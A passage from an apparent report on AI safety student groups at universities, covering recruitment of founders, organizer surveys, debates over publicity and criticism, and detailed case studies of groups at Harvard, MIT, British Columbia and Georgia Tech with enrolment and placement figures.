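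By 2026 supporters had begun recruiting founders instead of waiting for them to appear. Chin and Rodskog, who had each founded a group, point out that a founder must have learned about AI safety without a campus group to teach them, know that outside help exists, and be willing to become "the AI safety person" on campus. Few students meet all three. With money from Kairos, the two started a project that searches LinkedIn, Reddit and online communities for suitable students and invites them to a 20-minute call. It then helps them find co-founders, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. For promising groups, it may also lend experienced organizers to do some of the work. The project began with American universities, but Chin has said it is likely to expand abroad.

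A group whose founder needed this much persuasion may be less likely to last after that person graduates. The project planned to launch its first groups in autumn 2026, so it is too early to know.

### What organizers of 13 groups agreed on

The 2024 guide began with an online meeting that June of 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities. So that organizers would not simply adopt one another's views, 11 groups were asked to write separate accounts of their work, and seven did. At a workshop in August, about 15 organizers voted on 21 claims drawn mainly from those accounts and discussed eight of them.

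Organizers all wanted frequent social events and thought groups should choose their members, hold some members-only events and remove inactive members. They agreed that mass emails were highly effective where universities allowed them, that graduate students were hard to attract, and that a few well-run programmes were better than many weak ones. Most thought groups should work with any AI ethics club on campus, though some warned against joint introductory courses that would dilute the focus on AI safety.

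Most organizers favoured turning away at least half the applicants to an introductory course, but they disagreed about whom to turn away. Some groups had begun to require a machine learning course and at least two completed years of university, while others admitted almost anyone. Organizers voted nine to three against choosing talent over motivation. They also noted that exclusivity attracts students on some campuses and puts them off on others.

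They voted seven to two and a half against requiring practical work, such as coding, in an introductory course (the half vote presumably came from someone undecided). They split almost evenly over whether groups should leave BlueDot's curriculum mostly unchanged. None of the 21 claims was about the balance between technical and policy topics. Only a handful of groups had offered anything on governance in 2022, and a group that wants to still needs someone able to lead it.

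The guide's headings don't always match these votes. One lists practical work as beneficial, and another recommends selecting mainly for talent, although most voters had opposed both. The authors marked both conclusions as uncertain. The votes are also weak evidence because the workshop was for organizers of leading groups, so people whose groups had failed weren't there to explain what went wrong.

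The advice soon became more selective. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* drew on ideas collected at the next workshop, in January, and recommended prioritizing graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. Kairos has since shifted toward expansion. It now believes that its most promising students can contribute within months, and it plans to start more groups and hire regional organizers who each serve several universities.

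### A first year in Vancouver

Lucy and Josh founded an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia in 2024, after meeting other organizers at a three-day workshop. They had hoped to get one to three students excited about the field, but more than 50 people came to their launch event. They accepted 32 of the 58 people who applied for their first technical course. They think free dinners, which few clubs at the university can afford, helped keep people coming.

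The organizers' attempts to get participants to do more mostly failed. Nobody did the optional project offered during the midterm break. A small hackathon in the week before final exams, with no mentors, drew two people. Only one participant from the first term wanted to lead a cohort in the second. The organizers had nobody to lead a governance course, so they held a drop-in policy reading group, which averaged about five people. They had decided against registering as an official club because of the paperwork, and then struggled all year to book rooms.

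The founders disagreed with many of their members about the purpose of the group. The leadership team had a range of concerns, from deepfakes to human extinction, and had advertised the group as a place to discuss all of these. Members who cared most about extinction were then consistently outnumbered, and the others kept asking for more discussion of present-day harms. Lucy and Josh advise founders who want to focus on catastrophic risks to start small and establish that focus before expanding.

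The course itself had little visible effect on career plans. At the first and seventh sessions, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they intended to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and the answers barely changed. Only 22 people answered the first time and 16 the second, and the founders could not track individuals because the survey was anonymous. Josh had expected many students to change direction once they heard strong arguments, since they put so little thought into choosing a career, and was surprised that so few did.

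About seven former participants now work in AI safety, and the founders believe the group influenced at least some of them. But they conclude that organizing a group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans". They still recommend organizing one to people who are new to the field, partly because that is how they entered it themselves. Both planned to move on to direct work in AI safety.

### Whether to mention existential risk

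In a 2022 essay, the Georgia Tech organizer advised group founders to leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of their publicity "to appear more mainstream". The Georgia Tech group's advertisements had emphasized recent deep learning research and how to make AI systems safe and beneficial.

There is a reasonable case for this advice. A phrase like "existential risk" can sound absurd in a one-paragraph email, and a student who would take the argument seriously after two hours of reading may delete the message. The advice also applied only to publicity, and the curriculum, which was public, discussed catastrophic risk openly within the first few weeks.

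But students who sign up for a course on deep learning have not been told its main purpose, and some may feel misled when they find out. Following the advice also attracts people who mainly want to learn how to build AI. The same essay warned that careless recruitment could lead students to work on making AI more powerful, and advertising that stresses exciting research and leaves out the danger makes that more likely.

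By 2024 most organizers had rejected the advice. Nine of those at the workshop agreed that advertising should mention existential or catastrophic risks, with half a vote against, although they allowed for milder wording such as "risks from advanced AI". But they voted eight to three and a half against being "as truthful as possible" in publicity if that included sounding gloomy. The statement combined honesty with pessimism, so it's unclear which they objected to.

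Groups had presented themselves to students in different ways even earlier. In September 2022 Gabriel Mukobi, who led the new group at Stanford, sent students an email that warned of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment" and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. The email did not mention effective altruism. The Buenos Aires group at first presented its course as a general look at AI's effects on society and introduced the more serious risks through the readings. One regular participant was a physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in research. No group appears to have tested how different wordings affected who applied and who stayed, although mailing lists would make this easy.

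### Criticism of campus recruitment

The Post's 2023 report presented the student groups as part of a campaign by wealthy donors to make rogue AI a priority at elite universities. According to the version in the Anchorage Daily News, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent to prevent an AI catastrophe. Student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, and groups could receive up to $100,000 for expenses.

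In a comment on *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023), Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy accepted that the funder had spent half a billion dollars on AI over eight years, but wrote that less than 5% had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. The $80,000 figure applied to someone taking a year off to organize full time in an expensive city. One typical American group had a budget of about $7,500, mostly for food and an annual retreat. Student organizers were therefore not usually well paid. However, 5% of half a billion dollars is $25 million, so the total could still have been very large for student clubs.

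Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and other AI ethicists objected that the movement draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about who gets a mortgage. Gertler compared this to climate change, where worry about a large rise in sea level doesn't distract people from today's storms, and added that both kinds of AI harm arise partly because systems don't behave as their designers intend. This is a good argument that the two concerns are compatible, but they still compete for students' time, as the Vancouver group found when its members disagreed about what to discuss.

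Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford course on human extinction, worried that the movement was cutting out academia. Its members published on their own online forums and revised their work in response to comments there, without review by outside experts. *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi's 2022 plan for the Stanford group, gave his concern some support. It proposed reaching a wide range of students and moving the most promising into a core group, while avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect the group's reputation. Two years later, organizers at the August workshop agreed that most large groups were doing too little to reach faculty.

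The habit of publishing outside journals has lasted, partly because people expect powerful AI soon. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center explains that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may see writing papers as a waste of time. This puts students at a disadvantage, since most of them will apply for jobs or PhD places with people who have never read the forums.

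*University EA Groups Need Fixing*, written by a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group after resigning, contains some of the sharpest criticism. It argues that retreats can be manipulative and that paying organizers may do harm. The author had once felt like a failure after a retreat because none of the newcomers had been persuaded, even though persuading them was not supposed to be the goal. Every highly engaged member the author knew had come to see AI safety as the most pressing problem, which could have resulted from good arguments or from social pressure. The account draws mainly on one campus and concerns effective altruism groups, but many AI safety groups took their methods, including retreats, from effective altruism groups.

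Organizers had already raised some of these problems. A talk in early 2023, published as *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, warned that groups can drive away capable people by being too zealous, too open or too exclusive. Mukobi told the Post it was understandable that some people found the movement cultish. The head of university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied to the Columbia critic that organizers now had to ask for stipends and that the Centre was considering ending them.

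Other doubts came from people who shared the movement's aims. In 2022 one effective altruist pointed out that Anthropic and Redwood Research were receiving about 100 applications for each technical opening, and argued that a club makes little sense if fewer than 1% of its members can get jobs in the field. A Georgia Tech organizer answered that vague job advertisements had attracted many unqualified applicants, and that ordinary AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are also hard to get.

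When Kairos announced its expansion in 2026, a commenter asked how it would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. An organizer of another university group replied that Kairos screens applicants for their motives, and that training one safety researcher would be worthwhile even if it also produced one person who worked on making AI more powerful, because far fewer people work on safety. The commenter objected that extra safety researchers, however good their motives, would speed up a company that could easily hire people to make its models more powerful but needed one safety researcher for every nine of them to keep up its pace. The commenter wanted Kairos to have a strong programme that encourages people to leave their jobs if they conclude that their work is making things worse.

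## Harvard and MIT: rapid growth in one semester

In the autumn of 2022, about 15 students at Harvard and MIT who met weekly to read AI alignment papers built two large organizations, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment. Students had founded the Harvard team that spring, after a semester of dinners and reading groups about threats to humanity's survival.

### What the groups did in three months

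The organizers published a review of the semester, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, shortly before the end of term.

| Programme | Intended for | Reported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory fellowship | Newcomers | Over 230 applicants, about 130 enrolled, about 60 still attending |
| Two governance fellowships | People interested in policy | 15 at the start, 14 still attending |
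| Research programme | Students who wanted a mentor | 20 students |
| Reading group on the science of deep learning | Newcomers at first, in practice experienced members | About 8 active participants |
| Two retreats | Keen newcomers, members and visiting researchers | 85 different people |

The organizers advertised the introductory course on the mailing lists and chat channels of advanced mathematics and computer science classes. They also asked well-connected students to message their friends. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem and put less weight on its moral importance. Those still attending at the end of term included undergraduates, PhD students and postdocs.

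About 46% of those who enrolled were still attending. In the first public round of the Cambridge course, 71% of participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. A commenter from Stanford wondered whether sections of about ten people had been too large. The governance fellowships lost only one person, but the same commenter suspected that most of their participants had already been interested in the subject.

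More than a dozen organizers each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked on them almost full time. The review gives no figure for spending, but later grants show how expensive the groups became. Open Philanthropy recommended $151,678 to lease the Harvard group's office and $143,751 for the MIT office. Good Ventures, a foundation that gives money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists a further grant of $1.17 million in October 2024 for the two groups' operating costs (*Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, 2024).

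### Changes to the Cambridge course

Sam Marks, who organized the introductory fellowship, adapted Richard Ngo's Cambridge curriculum. Seven weekly meetings of 90 minutes became ten meetings of two hours, and participants did all the reading during the meetings. The total time, including preparation at home, fell from about 28 hours to 20. The organizers thought that people understood the readings much better with this format, and saw no sign that the longer meetings tired them.

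Having 13 sections also let the organizers test the readings. If a text didn't work well in the sections that met early in the week, they replaced it before the other sections read it, which a group with only one section can't do. Sometimes they gave different texts to different sections and compared the results.

Many participants said their favourite topic was interpretability. It came in weeks 7 and 8, after many others had already left, so the organizers planned to introduce technical material sooner. But one of them, replying to an organizer from the University of Southern California, warned that any course on AI attracts people who are excited about the technology and care little about safety. Starting with several weeks on safety, as the course had done, gives these people a chance to leave before the technical teaching begins. Moving the technical material forward might therefore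 improve retention partly by keeping people the groups did not especially want to train.

### From the first course to research

The programmes were supposed to lead into one another. A newcomer would take the introductory course, meet researchers at a retreat, learn to build neural networks at a winter bootcamp and then work on a project with a mentor. Members who already knew the basics met each week to read new research.

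The order was different in the first semester, when the research programme started in late October, while the introductory course was still running, and the bootcamp followed in January. One organizer guessed that there were six to ten projects and that almost none of the students had done research before. The organizer had told students in advance that some projects probably wouldn't help with alignment but would teach them research skills.

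The retreats brought students together with staff from Redwood Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. The organizers considered the retreats unusually effective because "multiple participants" at each said they were now much more likely to pursue a career in the field. The organizers did not report how many of the 85 participants said this, or whether those people still felt the same a month later.

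The two groups still hold a joint weekend workshop every semester. *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon student's experience of one. In one session, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under various kinds of regulation. On the second day, the student talked with people from ten in the morning until five the next morning, and many of them expected AI to take over research within a few years. The student had arrived distrustful of AI companies and determined to go to graduate school, but left considering working in industry first and taking the prospect of superintelligence more seriously. A weekend like this lets people meet researchers they would otherwise struggle to reach. It also surrounds them with people who mostly agree with one another, and only one of the second day's speakers was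 an academic.

### Beginners and experienced members

One of the organizers' two main regrets was that many more people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard. They suggested that this might be because the MIT group had no office, started its course later and had fewer participants who joined with friends, or because MIT students disliked reading groups. Almost all of Harvard's meetings took place in its office, while MIT's moved between classrooms. The organizers planned to open an MIT office in February 2023, but the two programmes differed in several ways, so it was hard to know how much an office would help.

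The organizers' second regret was neglecting people who were already committed. They had meant to spend more time on programming skills and research, but changed their plans when they received more strong applications than expected. At MIT, meetings for experienced members started only late in the term. Full members at Harvard had little to attend besides a weekly reading meeting and the retreats.

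Most of them could not lead introductory sections either, because the organizers had found PhD students and professional researchers to do it. According to the review, these facilitators improved the discussions and made the atmosphere more professional. But Harvard's high standard for facilitators also closed off a role that had given former participants in Cambridge something to do next.

The introductory course also used time that could have gone to research. Thirteen two-hour sections took at least 26 hours of facilitators' time every week. One organizer thought an hour a week was plenty for mentoring a project, so the same people could in principle have supervised 26 more projects. But enough students would have been hard to find. Most full members were too busy for the research programme, and many of the newcomers the programme attracted were more interested in AI than in safety.

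Student groups need beginners because they lose members to graduation every year. Adding an introductory section is fairly easy when the curriculum already exists, since it takes only a room, some food and one more facilitator. Advanced work is harder to add because it needs mentors and each project suits only a few people. An introductory course with 230 applicants also looks like a success immediately, while experienced members who get bored may quietly stop coming.

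Most of the newcomers did not become members of the Harvard group, at least not straight away. In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that the group had grown to 35 students from Harvard and MIT, with about 50 others in its fellowship. The group had gained about 20 members since before the semester in which it and the MIT group enrolled 130 newcomers, although the MIT group may have gained others.

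### How two Harvard students reached their jobs

Adam Kaufman, the student who went from the Harvard group's reading course to a job at Redwood Research, told Asya Bergal which steps had mattered most. He said that without the group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. He thought that talking to Buck Shlegeris in a hot tub at the retreat had probably led to his job, and that he would not have taken it without first interning at Redwood through MATS.

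The student groups helped Kaufman make friends and brought him and Shlegeris to the same retreat, but they could not give him a place in MATS or a project at Redwood. His fear of superintelligent AI did not come from the groups either, although he had not expected such AI in his lifetime. Better language models, which he would have seen without the groups, helped convince him that the problem was urgent.

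Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, started at Harvard before it had a formal AI safety group. As a freshman he received *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, and joined seven to ten students who discussed the subject every week in a dining hall. He went to a long workshop in California and, the following winter, to REMIX, Redwood's interpretability bootcamp. He then applied for a summer internship at Redwood. Later he directed the Harvard group, worked with the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and joined OpenAI after several people persuaded him to.

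Wu gives much of the credit to other students in the Harvard group, who reminded him to apply for things and made him feel that they believed in him. He thinks he would have been much less likely to attend REMIX without them. An organizer can give this kind of help with a few messages and conversations. Because Wu was already involved before the large introductory course began, his story is better evidence for supporting promising members than for enrolling 130 beginners.

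Bergal says she partly cherry-picked these stories, and her list would not have included someone who received the same attention but went into finance.

### The two groups since 2022

The Harvard group had renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) by the time Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) profiled one of its members. MIT AI Alignment has kept its name.

| | AISST (Harvard) | MIT AI Alignment |
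|---|---|---|
| Reported size | About 95 members in 2025 | Over 300 active members in 2026 |
| Introductory courses | Eight weeks, technical or policy | Eight weeks, covering both |
| Reported research | Over 24 papers and policy works in summer 2024 | 43 papers by members and alumni |

The difference in size may partly reflect how the groups count members. AISST has "a high bar for membership" and generally expects applicants to have finished an introductory course. MIT AI Alignment also selects its members, but its home page doesn't define "active" member. The group accepts students from other universities and independent researchers in the Boston area, so its 300 members are not all at MIT.

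Harvard's technical course is now smaller than the one the two groups ran in 2022. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* reports that in a typical past semester over a hundred people applied and about half got in. Student members with research experience now lead the sections at both universities, a role the 2022 organizers had mostly reserved for outside researchers. MIT AI Alignment still has sections of about ten, but with two facilitators each.

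In 2022, the organizers of MIT AI Alignment mostly advertised interesting technical problems. *About MAIA* now describes the group as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI".

Both groups name well-known organizations where members have worked, including OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood, but they don't report how many people got jobs. The research totals are also hard to interpret. AISST (2024) describes about 25 works from that summer, three of them on medical scanning. Marks, by then a researcher at Anthropic, contributed to five of the 25, and several other contributors were PhD students or postdocs. AISST acknowledges that many members arrive "equipped to contribute", so the list is better evidence of who belongs to the group than of what they learned there.

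Much of the groups' stability comes from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). Kuhan, Trevor and colleagues introduced it in December 2022, in *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative hiring*, as an organization that would support Boston-area students and hire full-time staff. Two of its four founders had run the autumn retreats. It is now the parent organization of both student groups. According to Manifund's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, it handles their grants and administration, so student organizers don't have to set up a new office and payroll each time a class graduates.

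CBAI also provides some of the advanced training that the groups neglected in 2022. With MIT AI Alignment it runs CAMBRIA, a bootcamp in which students learn to reproduce machine learning papers. It also runs its own paid research fellowships, including a ten-week spring programme that offered $8,000 and free housing, according to *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. Those fellows share a workspace with the student groups. CBAI announced in a job advertisement, *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, that it would double the number of fellows and quadruple its staff in 2026.

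### Would this work at other universities?

Any group can print the readings, serve dinner and ask members to message their friends, as the Harvard and MIT groups did, but it is much harder to find a dozen researchers to lead discussions. When the organizer from the University of Southern California asked whether to start a research programme without experienced mentors, the Harvard and MIT organizer advised against it because badly supervised projects can frustrate students and put them off the field. Technical training would be almost as valuable and much easier to do well.

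Technical training still depends on time and staff, as the group at the University of British Columbia found. Lucy and Josh's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a course led by one PhD student on Thursday evenings, when participants were tired from lectures. The course admitted 15 people and few dropped out, but after seven weeks they were only halfway through the first chapter of the curriculum. A couple of them wanted to apply for research fellowships, but the founders had not heard of any acceptances. CAMBRIA uses the same curriculum but runs between semesters and has experienced teaching assistants.

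The students also differ. Harvard and MIT attract many people who could get competitive research jobs without joining a club, and Boston has enough PhD students and postdocs to teach them. A group elsewhere could copy the whole programme and place fewer people, but it might make more difference to each of them if they had no other way to meet researchers. The Harvard and MIT groups have not published the figures needed to compare. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025 2026* reports that the group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in one year, and it too recommends spending a lot of organizers' time on the most promising people.

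The money spent in Boston could also support many smaller groups. A typical American group has a budget of about $7,500, so the $1.17 million grant of October 2024 could fund more than 150 of them, and there are only about 100 groups in the world. Some of the benefit reaches students elsewhere. The Carnegie Mellon student attended the workshop as a visitor, and Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* lists $78,000 for CBAI to train organizers from other universities. A weekend of training can teach organizers a curriculum and some good habits, but they return to campuses where their groups have no office or paid staff.

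## Georgia Tech: four years of records from one group

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published more of the figures needed for such a comparison than the Boston groups have. It describes itself as the biggest AI safety organization in Atlanta, which suggests that it has few professional researchers nearby. Its organizers have published results from 2022 on participants' career plans, from 2024–25 on how many participants became active in the group, and from 2025–26 on where members found positions.

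### The first course, in 2022

According to Georgia Tech, Gaurav Sett founded the AI safety group in 2022. The university's effective altruism group ran that year's course. From February to April, 33 people took the course, which used the Cambridge curriculum, and about 30 of them were new to the effective altruism group. An organizer reported soon afterwards that about 15 of the 33 now planned to work in AI safety.

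The number of newcomers is less impressive because the effective altruism group had started only in August 2021, so few students had had time to come across it. The organizer also acknowledged that some participants already knew about AI safety from online forums and videos. The course reached people the group had not met before, but nobody recorded how many of them were new to AI safety.

Fifteen out of 33 is a high share, but this figure also has no baseline, and some of the 15 may already have had the same plan in January. No later account describes what the 33 went on to do.

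### Most active members had taken the course

By 2024–25 the group was running a six-week technical course based on BlueDot Impact's. Yixiong and Parv's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports more than 160 applications that year and 16 cohorts of six to eight students. That makes 96 to 128 participants, so the group accepted more than half of its applicants.

The two organizers estimate that over 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken the course, but that fewer than 20% of the people who take it become engaged members. Both would be true if, for example, 110 people took the course, 20 of them became engaged members, and two other people became engaged members without taking it. Then 20 of the 22 engaged members (91%) would have taken the course, but only 18% of the people who took it would have become engaged members.

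The 90% is partly a result of how the group recruited. Every semester it invited promising participants to become organizers, and people could apply for its research programmes after finishing the course. Someone who skipped the course had few other ways to get involved. The 20% is more useful to a student planning a new group, who should expect to teach at least five people for each one who stays.

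The group also tried recruiting through a hackathon, a weekend contest in which teams build software. Yixiong's *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* describes a track on testing AI systems that the group ran within the university's biggest AI hackathon. The hackathon drew about 350 people, and about 50 of them, in 16 teams, entered the safety track. Only six of their projects were solid, partly because teams could submit the same work to as many tracks as they liked. The top two teams won cash and guaranteed places in the next spring's course.

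Yixiong and Parv report that about half of the people who submitted something later took the course or became engaged members. This is much higher than the course's 20%, but the standard was lower, because enrolling in the course was enough to count.

### Admissions and attendance in 2025–26

In early 2025, about a dozen members spent roughly three weeks answering the US government's requests for advice on its AI plans. They became the group's governance team, and by that autumn the group offered an introductory policy course alongside the technical one.

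| Course | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | About 58 | 39% | 28 | 30 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | About 22 | 23% | 5 | 17 |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% | 50 | 18 |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% | 11 | 10 |

The organizers attribute the higher acceptance rate in spring to the smaller number of applicants. They had too little capacity in the autumn and believe they missed several excellent people. Someone they rejected in September might therefore have been accepted in January with the same application.

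Only 70 of the roughly 169 people accepted were undergraduates, and 27 were not students. This fits a plan from mid-2025, when Yixiong and Parv argued that a first-year student would need at least two years to become useful to a company, while most graduate students only had to redirect their research. In the autumn technical course, the group accepted 27% of undergraduate applicants and 53% of master's students. In the spring, it accepted 76% of each.

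Technical cohorts ended the courses at about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts at about 85%. If everyone accepted had started, about 63 of 126 people would have finished the technical course and about 37 of 43 the policy course.

Several things could explain the gap. The policy course was harder to get into in the autumn, so its participants may have been keener, although the two courses were equally open in the spring. More of its participants had left university, which may have given them steadier schedules or a clearer professional reason to attend. The technical readings may also have been too difficult or too narrow. The Harvard and MIT groups saw a similar pattern in 2022.

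The policy course kept more people even though about 63% of its participants met online, compared with 38% of the technical ones, so online teaching does not explain the gap. The organizers find engagement easier to maintain in person, and they may be right about cohorts within the same course. They have not published attendance by format or by term, either of which would help separate these explanations.

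Attendance also overstates how much people learned. According to the feedback forms, some participants were extremely engaged, while many stopped coming or stopped doing the readings.

### What counts as a placement

In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025 2026*, published on July 24, 2026, the organizers report that more than 15 members had obtained paid fellowships or full-time roles since the previous update in mid-2025.

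The positions the organizers list range from jobs, such as one at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, to research fellowships, such as MATS and Astra, which usually last a few months. The list also includes grants from Coefficient Giving, positions at the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute (a Washington think tank), and many places in SPAR. Mikhail's *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) classes SPAR as part-time and unpaid, so places there should not be among the 15. The organizers don't say how many of the 15 were of each kind, and 15 summer fellowships would be a much smaller achievement than 15 permanent jobs.

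Dividing 15 by the 169 people admitted that year gives 9%, but this is not a success rate because the two numbers count different people. Parv, who took a fellowship at Astra and is now chief of staff at METR, was already an organizer in 2024–25, before any of the 169 applied. Most of those who finished the course in spring 2026 had had only a few months to find a position. Dividing by the group's 50 to 100 active members would give 15% to 30%, but people usually become active members because they are already committed. Measuring a success rate would require following everyone admitted in a given term for, say, two years.

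The organizers call 2025–26 an outlier. If they are right, the next year's number will probably be lower even if the group is run just as well.

Georgia Tech also reports that members published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years. Until 2025, only the group's most involved members did research, and most of them were organizers, so the papers are better evidence of what the core members can do than of what the course teaches. Georgia Tech names Yixiong as the leader of the group's work on steering the behaviour of language models.

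### One-to-one meetings

The organizers' main advice to other groups is to find a few exceptional people and give them a lot of attention. They think groups probably neglect one-to-one meetings more than any other tool. An organizer takes a newcomer to dinner or for coffee, asks what they think about AI and what they want to do, and suggests a next step. Newcomers arrive with different assumptions, and an organizer can respond to each person's in a way that isn't possible with a reading list.

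The group's leaders hold about four such meetings a week with new people, which would be about 120 over 30 teaching weeks. They also pair each new organizer with an experienced one for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. When someone seems promising, the leaders recommend them for research projects, pay for their trips to workshops, or suggest that they become an organizer. The leaders look for impressive work in the person's own field, reliability, and a willingness to change plans when the evidence changes.

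The organizers of Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative describe three success stories. Yixiong had dinner with Parv on a Tuesday and made him an organizer by the following week. Yixiong and Parv then met Glenn Matlin, a PhD student, to hear about his research. They kept talking, and Matlin went on to MATS and is starting an organization. Andrew joined through a friendship with Yixiong and a pizza with another organizer. The organizers don't mention any later position for him.

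Matlin himself gave more credit to the course, telling Georgia Tech that summarizing research for it had helped him apply to MATS. He also recruited undergraduates from the group for his own projects, so he was hardly a beginner who needed direction. The conversations and the course may both have helped him, but neither account shows what he would have done without them.

A bigger difficulty is that, according to the organizers, almost everyone in the group who completed a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to stay in the field, showed an interest in AI safety early on. Organizers naturally spend more time with interested people, who are also more likely to apply for fellowships with or without that attention. The members whom organizers met most often would then do best even if the meetings had no effect.

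The remark is still useful as advice about whom to meet. If early interest predicts who will stay, an organizer with five free hours should probably spend them on the two participants who keep asking questions. But the remark undermines the idea that conversations turn indifferent students into safety researchers. The organizers say that raising someone's ambitions is often a self-fulfilling prophecy. Overlooking a student can be self-fulfilling too, because that student gets fewer recommendations and trips and may then achieve less, which makes the organizers' original judgement look correct.

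Some people do describe being drawn in when they had little prior interest. A former member commented on the retrospective that the group had played a large part in introducing them to existential risk. They said they later took research fellowships and now work on AI safety full time. Roman's *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argues that the field makes too little use of people who encourage their friends. In a comment on it, a mid-career grantmaker wrote that AI safety had been "vaguely on my radar for years". After seeing a job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker contacted a college classmate who worked there. The classmate sent encouragement and links, and kept in touch after the application failed. The grantmaker later took a BlueDot course and thought this would have been very unlikely without the classmate's support. Personal contact seems to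 have sustained a weak interest after a rejection, which is a more modest effect than creating the interest but may be common.

The group could test its advice with little effort by asking applicants how interested they already are, offering a series of meetings to a random half of those with similar answers, and comparing the two halves a year or two later. With about 170 participants a year, it would need data from several years or several universities to detect anything but a large effect.

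The best evidence that one-to-one meetings work may come from the group's outreach to professors. In 2025 Yixiong and Parv recalled a long period when no professors were actively interested in AI safety. The following year organizers met individually with about eight professors who were new to the group. By their account, these meetings led to several research projects and a free conference room. More than six faculty members also promised to contribute to a research centre for AI safety, and the dean of computing approved the idea. Early interest is a less likely explanation here. However, AI was in the news much more by then, and verbal promises require little commitment from professors.

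### The gap between an introductory course and research

A student who finishes the introductory course can discuss the main problems in AI safety but usually cannot yet do research on them. The group has tried several ways to prepare students for research, and most of these methods failed.

In March 2025 the group began study groups based on ARENA, a demanding programming curriculum for people who want to do alignment research. Members worked through the material largely on their own, met to keep one another on track and could ask for a mentor. Most of the first eight participants planned to become full-time safety researchers, which seemed promising. But only two of about 40 participants still work with the group, and the organizers have closed the programme. They concluded that nobody can run such a demanding course with so little contact.

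Two out of 40 is a poor result if the aim was to find new colleagues. The organizers counted only people who still work with the group, so we can't tell how many of the other 38 learned something useful or found positions elsewhere. At the University of British Columbia, a PhD student taught a course on the same curriculum in person and few participants dropped out, which supports the Georgia Tech organizers' explanation. However, the PhD student told Lucy and Josh that the good attendance was mostly luck and that food had probably mattered most.

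Research projects did somewhat better. More than 30 students answered a call for researchers in April 2025, and six projects were under way that summer, mentored by professors and managed by experienced organizers. The 2025–26 retrospective describes six projects, possibly the same ones, for which organizers suggested ideas, formed teams and did some of the mentoring. The organizers expect two to produce something publishable, both much later than planned. One in three is not obviously bad for beginners, but the projects took a lot of organizers' time. Both participants and managers said they had been too busy. The organizers also think that joining was too easy, so people signed up and then did little.

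In another attempt, the group asked past participants to look through SPAR's projects, choose a few mentors, propose ideas and spend a week or two on research. Organizers offered to help them contact mentors afterwards. None of the participants went on to do an independent project.

Outside programmes are the obvious alternative, but they are hard to enter. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. For people who applied to several projects, that is roughly a 5% chance per application. Competition has since increased. Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people in a later round that drew 6,000 applications, which would be a little over 8% if each application came from a different person.

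Paid fellowships are even harder to get into. Mikhail puts the acceptance rate at about 5% for MATS in summer 2026 and at most 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship in autumn 2025, which took 32 people from over 2,000 applications. Mikhail thinks, based on anecdotal evidence, that the typical person accepted is already the first author of a paper at a leading machine learning conference or has done something equivalent. Students may therefore need to produce good research before they can get the training that would help them do so.

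The skills applicants lack are also hard to teach in a discussion group. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* lists the skills that organizations find missing and emphasizes "research taste", which means recognizing a promising question, keeping a project to a manageable size and deciding what to do next without constant guidance. People generally learn this by doing research with someone more experienced, and the Georgia Tech group has lacked mentors.

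Organizers at other universities disagree about how much of this training a student group should provide. An organizer from the University of Chicago, commenting on the 2025 retrospective, said that giving very junior students their first research experience was among the most valuable things that group did. The organizer thought it might bring them into the field a year sooner, though they would still need at least three years. The organizer also acknowledged being unusually doubtful that powerful AI will arrive soon, which makes a slow route look better.

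The Georgia Tech group replied that more than 95% of the new undergraduates who ask to do research with it have already had some exposure to technical research. Their next step is a first publication on AI safety, which requires a stronger team and closer supervision. The two groups may attract different students.

Kairos thinks short, in-person workshops are the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to start working on it full time. It planned six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. Workshops can provide motivation and contacts, but not the missing research experience. Georgia Tech's group already sends promising members to similar events.

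The Georgia Tech organizers wonder whether the gap needs closing, since contributing to the field eventually requires initiative. They have a point, but the gap also favors students with free time. A student with a part-time job and a heavy course load may have plenty of initiative and still be unable to spend months on an unpaid project.

### Changes to the courses

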